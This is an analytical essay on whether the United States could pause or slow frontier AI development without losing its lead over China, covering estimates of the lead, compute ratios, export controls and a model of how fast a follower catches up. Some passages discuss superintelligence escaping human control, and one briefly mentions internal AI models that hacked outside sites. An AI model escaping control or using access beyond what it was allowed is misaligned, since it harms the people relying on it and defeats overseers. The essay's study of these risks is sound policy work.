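To slow down safely within its lead, a government has to know roughly how large that lead is. This is hard to judge because, as Bauschard's question "lead in what?" suggests, a country could have months to spare in one field and none in another. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, phones and hospitals. Bauschard thinks the lead that matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the victim can't detect or repel.

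Estimates of the lead vary even for models alone. Amodei puts it at six to twelve months, and Parrack at a few months. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. A government that planned an eighteen-month pause but had only a six-month lead would lose first place a third of the way through.

New releases can also quickly change estimates of the American lead. In July 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Pacing may make the lead even harder to estimate. Outsiders mostly compare publicly available models, so they underestimate the American lead when Anthropic holds back its newest ones. Chinese laboratories could also keep their best models private,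 which would cause outsiders to overestimate the lead.

Given this uncertainty, a careful leader would keep some of its lead in reserve. Shulman's argument about slack supports this. If the lead might be as short as six months and the leader wants to keep three, it can slow down by three months. That is enough for Anthropic's six-week delay but far short of the year or two that Amodei would like. Parrack's fallback argument is that even if the two countries drew level, America could still run about nine times as much AI. This would help against a hostile rival, but it would do less to stop a careless one from losing control of its systems.

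People who fear AI more than they fear China object to limiting a slowdown to the length of the lead, because making AI safe may take longer. If it takes three years and the lead is one, under the budget argument America would press ahead with the problem unsolved. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who proposes to slow down when the only safe course is to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

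### Dependence on export controls

The size of the budget also depends on American policy towards China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 policy paper that democracies largely needed to avoid squandering their advantage. Amodei backs three bills in this area in his sequel, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. A plan to slow down within the lead therefore includes holding China back, and it becomes riskier if that fails.

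In the earlier example, an eight-month lead lasted 32 months with the leader at half speed and the follower at three quarters. If smuggled chips or a change of policy in Washington brought the follower up to full speed from the start, the lead would last only 16 months. The leader would have to cut its planned safety work in half or speed up again before finishing it.

Chip controls also leave other routes open. In July 2026, two months before Amodei proposed using up part of the lead, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, without permission. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that the company used this to argue for tighter export controls. If the warning was right, the lead was shrinking even though American companies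 had not slowed down. A leader that wants to slow down would have to account for those losses before deciding for how long. It may learn of them late, because stolen methods and smuggled chips can take months to show up in a rival's models.

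## The case that a one-sided pause still lowers the risk

Amodei and the opponents of a slowdown both judge it by how many months of lead it would give up. People who defend a one-sided pause care more about when anyone first builds an AI that its developers cannot control. An American halt could delay that even if it let China catch up. There are three arguments for this view: that followers copy the leader, that an uncontrolled AI would harm every country, and that a halt could lead to a treaty. They depend on different facts, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

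### Who would pause without China

Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, said in the exchange about Sharpe's essay that her group wants an international pause, but that she personally thinks a one-sided pause would make the world safer than no pause. Shulman also ranks a joint pause first but, without a treaty, prefers no pause to a one-sided one.

Elmore also argued on moral grounds that everyone ought to stop advancing dangerous capabilities whether or not others do. This argument does not depend on what a pause would achieve, so evidence about China's speed could not refute it. But it also does not show that a pause would lower the risk.

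Others accept only a joint pause. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* offers to criticise anyone who really demands a unilateral pause "just as hard" as the opponent does. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei wrote on 6 December 2026 that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it worth trying.

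Some politicians have called for a domestic pause without making their position on China as clear. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Axios 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). He also wants Trump and Xi to agree to an international pause, as even a Daily Wire column hostile to him reports (*Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*). On 7 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on advanced models and on building data centres, and for a halt to chip sales to China (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). An immediate American pause would begin before anyone could negotiate a treaty, and withholding chips would slow China without its consent.

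### What a follower loses when the leader stops

Elmore mainly argues that if the United States stopped, its competitors would have no new American research to imitate and would take longer to make the same discoveries. *America First*, a newsletter essay written after Moonshot released Kimi K3, makes a similar argument. Americans often claim both that China would overtake them if they slowed down and that Chinese models improve by copying American ones. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone, without a treaty.

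Suppose AI becomes uncontrollable at a level that the United States would reach in 12 months, and China is eight months behind. If the United States halts and China continues at America's former pace, China reaches that level in 20 months, so the world gains eight months even if China's progress didn't depend on American work. If China moves at half that pace because it has no American work to copy, it takes 40 months.

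The true delay would probably fall between these figures. Existing models would probably stay in use, so Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they caught up. Copying can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it. In the example, China would catch up after eight months at full speed, then need another 24 months at half speed, for a total of 32. Elmore and Shulman could then both be right, because progress towards dangerous AI would slow worldwide, but the two countries would also end up in the close race that Shulman fears.

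The argument is weakest if China can do most of the research itself. If it could keep up nine tenths of America's pace without any American work to copy, it would reach the dangerous level after about 21 months, little more than a month later than if it had kept up the full pace throughout. *America First* concedes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use, and stay within months of the frontier with less compute. It describes its argument as speculation and calls for a measure of how much the public capabilities of American models contributed to each foreign model.

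Slower releases would also deny a follower material to copy, with less sacrifice than a pause. The same essay points out that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research nearly as much, and so keep their lead. Copying would then be a reason to withhold models rather than to stop developing them. But withholding models would do little about the danger from those inside the laboratories, such as the internal models that hacked outside sites in the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

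### An uncontrolled system harms everyone

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that if developers build superintelligence soon, the default outcome is loss of control, which would probably lead to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied this danger for many years. If they are right, the danger is the same whichever country builds the system. The leader would probably reach the dangerous level first, so halting the leader removes the earliest danger. The Center for American Progress wants Washington and Beijing to discuss loss of control despite their distrust, though it was writing about dialogue, not a pause.

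Whether a one-sided pause lowers the total risk depends on how many superintelligences would be built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of escaping control and a Chinese one, built less carefully, has a 40 per cent chance. If both countries build one and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 58 per cent. If only China builds one, the chance is 40 per cent. In this example, an American pause lowers the risk even though it removes the more careful developer, because one fewer superintelligence is built.

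But perhaps the first country to succeed could stop everyone else from trying. The risk would then be 30 per cent if America went first and 40 per cent if it paused and China went first, so the pause would increase it. Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts there would be. People who want America to win tend to picture a single decisive attempt, while people who fear every laboratory equally tend to picture many.

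Even with only one attempt, a pause could help if people used the delay well. Safety research could lower the Chinese risk, though it would have to cut it by more than a quarter to bring it below 30 per cent. American researchers could publish their methods, and Chinese developers could copy them, as they copy other work, if they chose to. The pause would also lower the risk if there were a better than one-in-four chance that it led to a treaty and that China then never built the system. Barnett and Scher think that learning to shape the goals of advanced AI may take decades. On that view, a delay of a year or two achieves little unless it leads to an agreement.

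Another participant in the exchange with Shulman suggested imagining that China had credibly paused alone and asking which benefits of that pause would also follow from an American one. Either pause would leave one fewer country building dangerous systems. But a Chinese pause would also widen the American lead and give the United States more time for safety, whereas an American pause would narrow that lead. The comparison therefore supports the argument about loss of control but does not answer Shulman's argument about slack.

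### A halt that opens negotiations

Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt that might last decades. Because international agreements are hard to reach, they suggest it may be easiest for the United States to halt at home first and then use its lead to negotiate with other countries. The domestic halt would last months or perhaps years, while governments worked out what to prohibit and how to check for violations. It would also be "a clear and costly signal" that the United States takes the danger seriously.

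Barnett and Scher present the United States pausing first as one possible order of events. Every country could instead stop at once, or the United States could force its rivals to stop first, and they leave open which is best. They say the United States can begin alone if its lead is large enough, but if the lead is small or gone, China must be part of the pause from the start. They do not expect a domestic halt to last, because other countries would eventually build systems that could escape control or threaten American sovereignty. Elmore thinks a one-sided pause is worth having even if nothing follows, while Barnett and Scher think most of its value comes from the agreement it might produce.

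A pause would be a believable signal that a government takes the danger of AI seriously. Stopping its own companies would mean giving up revenue and months of lead, which a government would be unlikely to do if it thought the danger was invented. The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay shows how little an announcement achieves. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, compared the companies' words with their conduct. Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years, and OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Ma Jihua told the newspaper that no company would actually slow down, a claim that a real halt would disprove.

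A one-sided pause would not answer the other Chinese complaint, that Americans talk of safety in order to preserve their advantage. Officials who believe this could see a pause as a trick to lock in America's lead, especially if the chip controls stayed in place. But the plan depends on a large lead, and Barnett and Scher list tight export controls among the ways to keep frontier development in the United States and allied countries. Slotkin also combines a pause with chip restrictions. The controls that give the two sides time to negotiate therefore also make the American offer look less sincere. Washington could promise to relax them as part of a deal, though it would have to keep them until China signed.

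China could also take the halt as a sign of weakness and catch up instead of negotiating. Lifland's plan to resume development if talks fail would protect the US lead, but Washington gives up less in a halt it can easily reverse, so the halt would be weaker evidence of what Washington believes.

Failures in their own models may sway Chinese leaders more than any American concession. Singer suggests in Leicht and Singer that Beijing's refusal to slow down may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own systems. A pause could give that evidence time to appear. If China is eight months behind and keeps its pace, its models would reach the level at which American ones began to misbehave by about the end of an eight-month American halt. The two governments would then be discussing a danger both had seen at home, but the United States would have used up its lead.

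### Whether winning is the danger

Barnett and Scher reject the assumption, behind the usual objection to a pause, that it would be good for the United States to win the race. They consider a national project in which the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. They rate the risks of loss of control, war, and lock-in (a harmful regime or set of values becoming permanent) as high, and only the risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors as low. These ratings are judgments, and readers who expect alignment to be easy will not share them.

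Even on a more optimistic view, the national project succeeds only if the United States keeps a substantial lead, avoids sabotage or escalation by rivals, prevents the technology from spreading, controls an AI that is rapidly improving itself, and turns its technical superiority into stable international control. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. At those odds, a pause gives up less than it would if victory were nearly certain.

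Racing also changes what rivals do. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build a nuclear arsenal. A race that looks worth entering on its own may do harm overall once rivals react. The Soviet Union had already started its programme during the war, and its first bomb closely followed a stolen American design. So the American effort sped up the Soviet one partly by giving it something to copy, which is Elmore's argument again. But China is already developing frontier AI, so an American pause would have to slow a race that has already begun.

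A more radical version of the argument applies even if American superintelligence would be perfectly obedient. During the Cold War, neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, so even the weaker one was safe from attack. But an American superintelligence might find a way to disable China's nuclear weapons. If Beijing saw that coming, it might attack while it still could. An American halt would remove both this reason to attack and one of China's strongest reasons to race.

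Chinese leaders would strike only if they recognised the decisive moment in time and preferred a nuclear war, with American retaliation, to living under American dominance, which is a lot to assume. An American halt would reassure them only if they could verify that the United States had no secret project. And if the halt let China pull far ahead, Washington would have the same reason to strike China. The argument therefore supports a joint halt much better than a one-sided one.

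## How large the American lead is and what it rests on

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The United States also has roughly five to ten times as much AI compute as China, which seems like a lead of years. Judging the American lead by compute alone therefore suggests that it would survive a long pause, whereas the gap between models suggests a short one at most.

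### The gap in months

Testers measure the gap by giving many models the same tasks, combining each model's results into a single score, and working out how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, adapts a method from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions (CAISI, 2026). It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, choosing the values that best fit the results. A model's chance of success on a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal.

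In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put China eight months behind.

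DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of two months, compared with eight in CAISI's, because the two chose different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program from one programming language into another, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Eight months is the more believable figure for V4 Pro, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

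The gap was smaller by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks it matched an American model from February, a lag of four months.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its own index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models, which have lately been Chinese, have trailed by an average of four months.

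The shorter lag does not necessarily mean that Chinese models are closer in ability. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch reports that the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months, not four. The most likely explanation is that progress has sped up. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that "the months are denser now" and put Moonshot's July model at least four months behind, with six as his best guess.

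Estimates of the lead differ partly because there is more than one way to count the lag. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. Counting from January gives a lag of eight months, and counting from May gives four. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines, which here would give about six months.

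The lowest estimates of the American lead came after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The model trailed only the two newest American models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported his claim in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

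Government testers at CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found a much wider gap in cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 may well be closer in other fields, but cyber skills are among those a government would most fear in a rival's hands.

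Later estimates have mostly returned to the middle of the range. Wang (2026), in *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) reported in *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates the lead at three to twelve months.

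### Percentages and unreleased models

News reports often give the gap between the US and China as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure as 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent.

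A small percentage gap in test scores can correspond to a lead of many months. The best American models scored a little over 150 on Epoch's index at the end of 2025. At 14 points of progress a year, a six-month lead is 7 points, or less than 5 per cent of that score. Old tests also hide differences because every good model gets nearly full marks. In CAISI's July comparison, GLM-5.2 was within a point of GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but 36 points behind it on PortBench. Percentages can show whether a gap is growing or shrinking on a given set of tests, but they are almost useless for deciding how long a country could pause.

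CAISI's July results also include an American model withheld from the public, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the table, scored 41 per cent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. Comparing only public models would therefore have understated the American lead on that test by almost half.

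On PortBench, though, Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5, and on another cyber test it was behind. So the gap between public models understates the American lead by an amount that depends on the skill being tested. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories also seemed to be moving away from open releases and withholding their best models.

### The compute ratio

Estimates of the compute gap also vary, though all of them put America far ahead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one (its reasoning is in *Why America Wins*). In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the researcher Lennart Heim gave shares of 77 and 12 per cent, a little over six to one, though the same article also gives a figure of roughly ten to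 one. Wang puts the ratio at about seven, Parrack at nine and Alexander at ten.

Estimates of the lead vary partly because some people count the chips each country has and others count the chips it is adding. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. America would add 31 times as much compute as China that year if there were no chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Offshore data centres also make the count less certain, since a Chinese company may train its models on American chips in Malaysia.

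The most lopsided figures come from Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026). It cites an analysis of the production plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

The Huawei figures are so much larger than the ratio between the countries because Chinese developers still rely heavily on American chips, bought before the controls, smuggled in, or rented abroad. The figures roughly indicate where China would stand if it had to supply itself. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work. For the two countries as a whole, the paper cites a study that expects a less extreme ratio of about 11 to one if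 Washington tightens the controls.

### Why so many chips buy so few months

Heim compares the difference to one between two manufacturers. A company with one production line can make a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten, but the rival can make far more units and try out more designs. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so China can stay close by putting enough chips into a few important projects, even though it has too few to run AI throughout its economy.

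The chips also belong to many companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. A model's quality depends on the compute its own developer can use, so the ratio of compute between leading laboratories matters more for the lead in models than the ratio between countries.

In Parrack's October 2026 estimate, America has about nine times China's compute, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. This implies that the Chinese laboratory's share of its country's chips is about two and a half times as large as the American laboratory's share. Research does not speed up in proportion to the resources put into it, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and ten researchers working side by side achieve less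 than one researcher working ten times as fast. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both sides have equally capable AI.

That is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles the speed. If speed grew with compute to the power 0.4 instead of 0.5, the American advantage would be about 1.65 times. With a power of 0.8, which might be more accurate if AI systems did nearly all the research, it would be about 2.7 times.

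Parrack uses the figure to argue that America could recover a lead it had used up on safety. Suppose an eight-month lead had shrunk to nothing. If the American laboratory then worked at 1.9 times China's speed, China would make only a little over half as much progress each month. The American lead would grow by nearly half a month each month and reach eight months again after about 17. If the American laboratory instead used only twice the Chinese laboratory's compute for research, it would work 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule and need about 27 months to rebuild the lead. Meanwhile, it could put more than 40 per cent of its compute into safety and security.

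The record since 2023 gives some reason for caution about Parrack's figure of 1.9. If American laboratories had worked at 1.9 times China's speed for two years, with neither side learning from the other, the gap would have grown by about half a month each month, or about 11 months in all. By Epoch's count, it has fluctuated around seven months and recently narrowed. Perhaps compute mattered less while people did most of the research, in which case Parrack's figure is a forecast for a time when AI does more of it. The other likely reason is that the figure compares only the two countries' homegrown efforts, and China has not relied only on its own research. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation,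 spying and the use of American models.

### What the advantage is worth

Alexander's estimate that ten times the compute is worth one to two years uses the ratio between countries. The advantage between leading laboratories is 3.5-fold, which is worth about 6.5 to 13 months if equal multiples of compute give equal amounts of time. The lower half of that range overlaps the measured lead of four to nine months, and China's gains from American work could account for the rest of the difference. Anthropic expects the lead to grow to 12 to 24 months if Washington stops both the smuggling and the distillation, so it too thinks that these leaks greatly reduce the lead that the chips would otherwise give.

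By the same conversion, current safety laws would shorten the American lead very little. Alexander looks at bills in California, New York and Congress that would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. People at AI laboratories told him that the testing might add 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and he guesses that the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1 per cent. Together, these would reduce America's tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold, a loss of three to six days if each factor of ten is worth one to two years.

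Alexander also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that there will be ten such measures. Ten measures that each added 10 per cent would multiply the cost of training by 2.6, equivalent to a delay of about five to ten months, or roughly the whole measured lead. A six-month pause would cause at least thirty times as much delay as the laws Alexander examined. His figures are good evidence against politicians' claim that safety testing will hand the race to China, but they don't support a pause.

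In the spring of 2025, Heim expected China to match American models within the year, but thought this mattered less than people feared because America could run about ten times as many AI workers in its laboratories, factories and offices. The forecast was too pessimistic, since CAISI still found an eight-month gap a year later, but the point about AI workers doesn't depend on it. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) builds on Heim's idea. If China spent half its compute on research and an American laboratory matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI.

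A pause on training would not reduce this advantage, so the more a country's strength depends on how much AI it can run, the less it loses by pausing. But extra copies cannot always make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 failed to take control of the target using any of the 41 software flaws, and nine copies of it would probably have failed too. The lead in months is the more relevant measure for tasks that one very capable model can do but no number of weaker ones can.

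### What could shrink the lead

The compute advantage depends on export controls, which have often failed. In a 2024 case described by Heim, Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, made about three million chip components for Huawei after a Chinese go-between placed the order. The components gave China about as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model from 2023. By comparison, estimates of ordinary smuggling at the time were in the tens of thousands of chips.

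In a more recent case, described in Anthropic's May paper, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The paper also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. This may be legal, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but as of May the Senate had not passed the bill.

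Legal sales could reduce the American lead more than smuggling. When the White House was considering letting Nvidia sell China an advanced chip, the Institute for Progress projected that the sales would cut America's advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about 1.7-fold. If America's advantage in total chip stocks fell to two to one, and the ratio between the leading laboratories fell in proportion, the leading Chinese laboratory would have more compute than the leading American one. But China might not buy that many chips. Wang notes that Beijing itself restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic ones.

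China could also make better use of its chips by pooling them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it gathers two thirds of its compute, or 10 per cent of the world's, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The American advantage is five to one between the countries, but at most two to one between these two projects. By the square-root rule, the American project would work only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. The forecasters still expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028. Pooling would also increase the compute needed for Parrack's plan. Parrack writes that an American laboratory could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, but by the AI Futures Project's figures the laboratory would need 38 to 50 per cent of its compute.

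Chinese chipmaking is a slower threat to the American lead. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build, and export controls keep those machines out of China. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the controls are well enforced. Wang thinks Chinese chipmakers are at least a decade from being competitive. If China could make the chips, it could expand quickly because it has plenty of electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. A one-year pause would end long before China caught up in chipmaking, but the decades-long halt that Barnett and Scher have in mind would give it time to do so, which is one more reason that halt would need China's agreement.

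A pause might drive resources abroad, as Belrose predicted, although researchers have so far mostly moved to America. Wang writes that American laboratories attract many of the world's AI engineers, including Chinese ones, with higher pay, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. A pause would remove part of that attraction, because researchers could no longer use the compute for frontier experiments. The pay might last, since companies would still be selling their existing models. China has about a seventh as much compute, and its government has cowed its technology entrepreneurs. That treatment may also deter investors, and the main Chinese share index had fallen 12 per cent in 2026 by the time Wang wrote. Other democracies would attract researchers more than China would, unless they had paused too.

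Chips are a greater worry than people, because a Chinese company can use them remotely. If American laboratories stopped training, data centre owners would have spare capacity and a strong incentive to rent it out. Alibaba and ByteDance already use such data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia would also have unsold chips and a stronger case for selling them to China. A government that paused training without first closing these routes could end up giving its rival the compute to catch up.

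## How fast a rival would catch up with a leader that stopped

If the United States halts with a six-month lead, China might need more than six months to catch up, because it would have less and less American work to learn from. The extra time depends on how much of China's progress comes from that work, which nobody has measured.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It does not show a calculation. In November, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presented an economic model built around these figures, which shows what would have to be true for the one-year estimate to be right.

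### Why the last stretch is the slowest

The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways. Its own research carries it forward by an amount a each month. It also closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month by diffusion, which here covers everything it gains from the leader's work. Its speed is therefore

a + δG

Suppose the gap is G₀ when the leader halts. From then on, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. The sum G + a/δ then shrinks at the constant rate δ, so after t months

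G + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt)

The follower draws level when G reaches zero. Setting G to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from the leader to its progress from its own research when the leader stopped. If u is 4, the follower was gaining four times as much from the leader as from its own research.

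If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the leader was also moving at a + δG₀, and its lead was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves a formula that depends only on u:

T/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

If a leader halts with a six-month lead and the follower owes four fifths of its progress to diffusion, the follower at first gains 0.8 months of progress each month from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, measured at the leader's old speed. The gap falls to 3.5 months after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.8 after nine, and it closes after about 12. The follower progresses more than three times as much in the first three months as in the last three, because in those final months it has almost nothing left to copy and depends on its own slow research.

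The same formula gives these catch-up times for other followers that start six months behind:

| Share of progress from diffusion | u | Catch-up time divided by lead | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.15 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.39 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.01 | 12.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.56 | 15.4 |

If the leader stopped, losing the chance to copy it would not delay a rival much unless the rival relied very heavily on copying. Even a rival that gets half its progress from the leader would take only about two months longer to catch up than one that copies nothing.

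### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and solved for the share of Chinese progress that would have to come from diffusion for both to be true. The answer is 80 per cent in the simple version above and 81 per cent in a fuller version in which AI speeds up research. Because the share was derived from the 12-month catch-up time, it can't be used as evidence for it. The share also depends heavily on the assumed lead. With the same catch-up time, it would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and the share "model-implied rather than directly measured".

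The fuller version also describes a future period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for this between 2027 and 2030. In that period, compute doubles every six months, and the follower's research speeds up as its models improve.

A rough check using compute suggests that the 81 per cent figure is too high. In Gan's fuller version, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed when both have equally capable models. Under the model's square-root rule, a country could reach that speed with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, and China has much more. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory works about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, which would put Chinese research at 53 per cent of the American speed. Diffusion would then supply the other 47 per cent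 of the progress China needs to keep pace, and a six-month lead would last about eight months. Similarly, in Gan's own variations, a follower whose research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's speed catches up in 7.6 months, and one with as much compute as the leader does so in 4.4 months without copying anything.

The 12-month estimate could still be right if Chinese laboratories get much less out of their chips than American ones do, or use more of them to serve customers. But in the model, the follower's research also stays on its old course after the leader halts, which may overstate the time it needs to catch up. A company that can no longer copy the leader has a reason to move people and chips into original work, and Belrose expected governments outside a pause to spend more. For a six-month lead, seven to nine months seems a safer planning figure than 12.

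### A leader that slows instead of stopping

Diffusion helps a leader that slows down more than one that stops. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month and heads towards the level at which these terms balance:

G = (v − a)/δ

If v is at least as large as a, that level is zero or more, and the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first. To avoid being overtaken, the leader therefore only has to match the speed of the follower's own research, which may be much slower than the follower's present speed.

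In the example with four fifths diffusion, a leader at half speed stays ahead indefinitely, and the gap settles at 2.25 months of progress. If the follower had kept its full speed, as in the simpler arithmetic for Amodei's budget, the same slowdown would have erased the six-month lead in a year. The slowdown still leaves the leader with less reserve, because if it later had to halt completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12.

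If Chinese research runs at 53 per cent of the American speed, slowing American research to half speed would leave it just short of the threshold. Even then, China would take about three years to catch up, because its gains from copying would shrink along the way. This supports pacing more than a halt, even if the 81 per cent figure is wrong.

Gan also states the threshold in terms of compute. At full speed, the leader puts half its compute into making models more capable. It could cut that share to 0.86 per cent of its compute and still stay ahead, but at 0.5 per cent the follower could pass it after about 20 months. The threshold is half the square of the follower's relative research speed, which is 13 per cent here, so it rises quickly if the follower is better at research. At a relative speed of 53 per cent, the leader would have to keep about 14 per cent of its compute on this work.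 A leader that stayed exactly at the threshold would have almost no time to respond if it had misjudged its rival.

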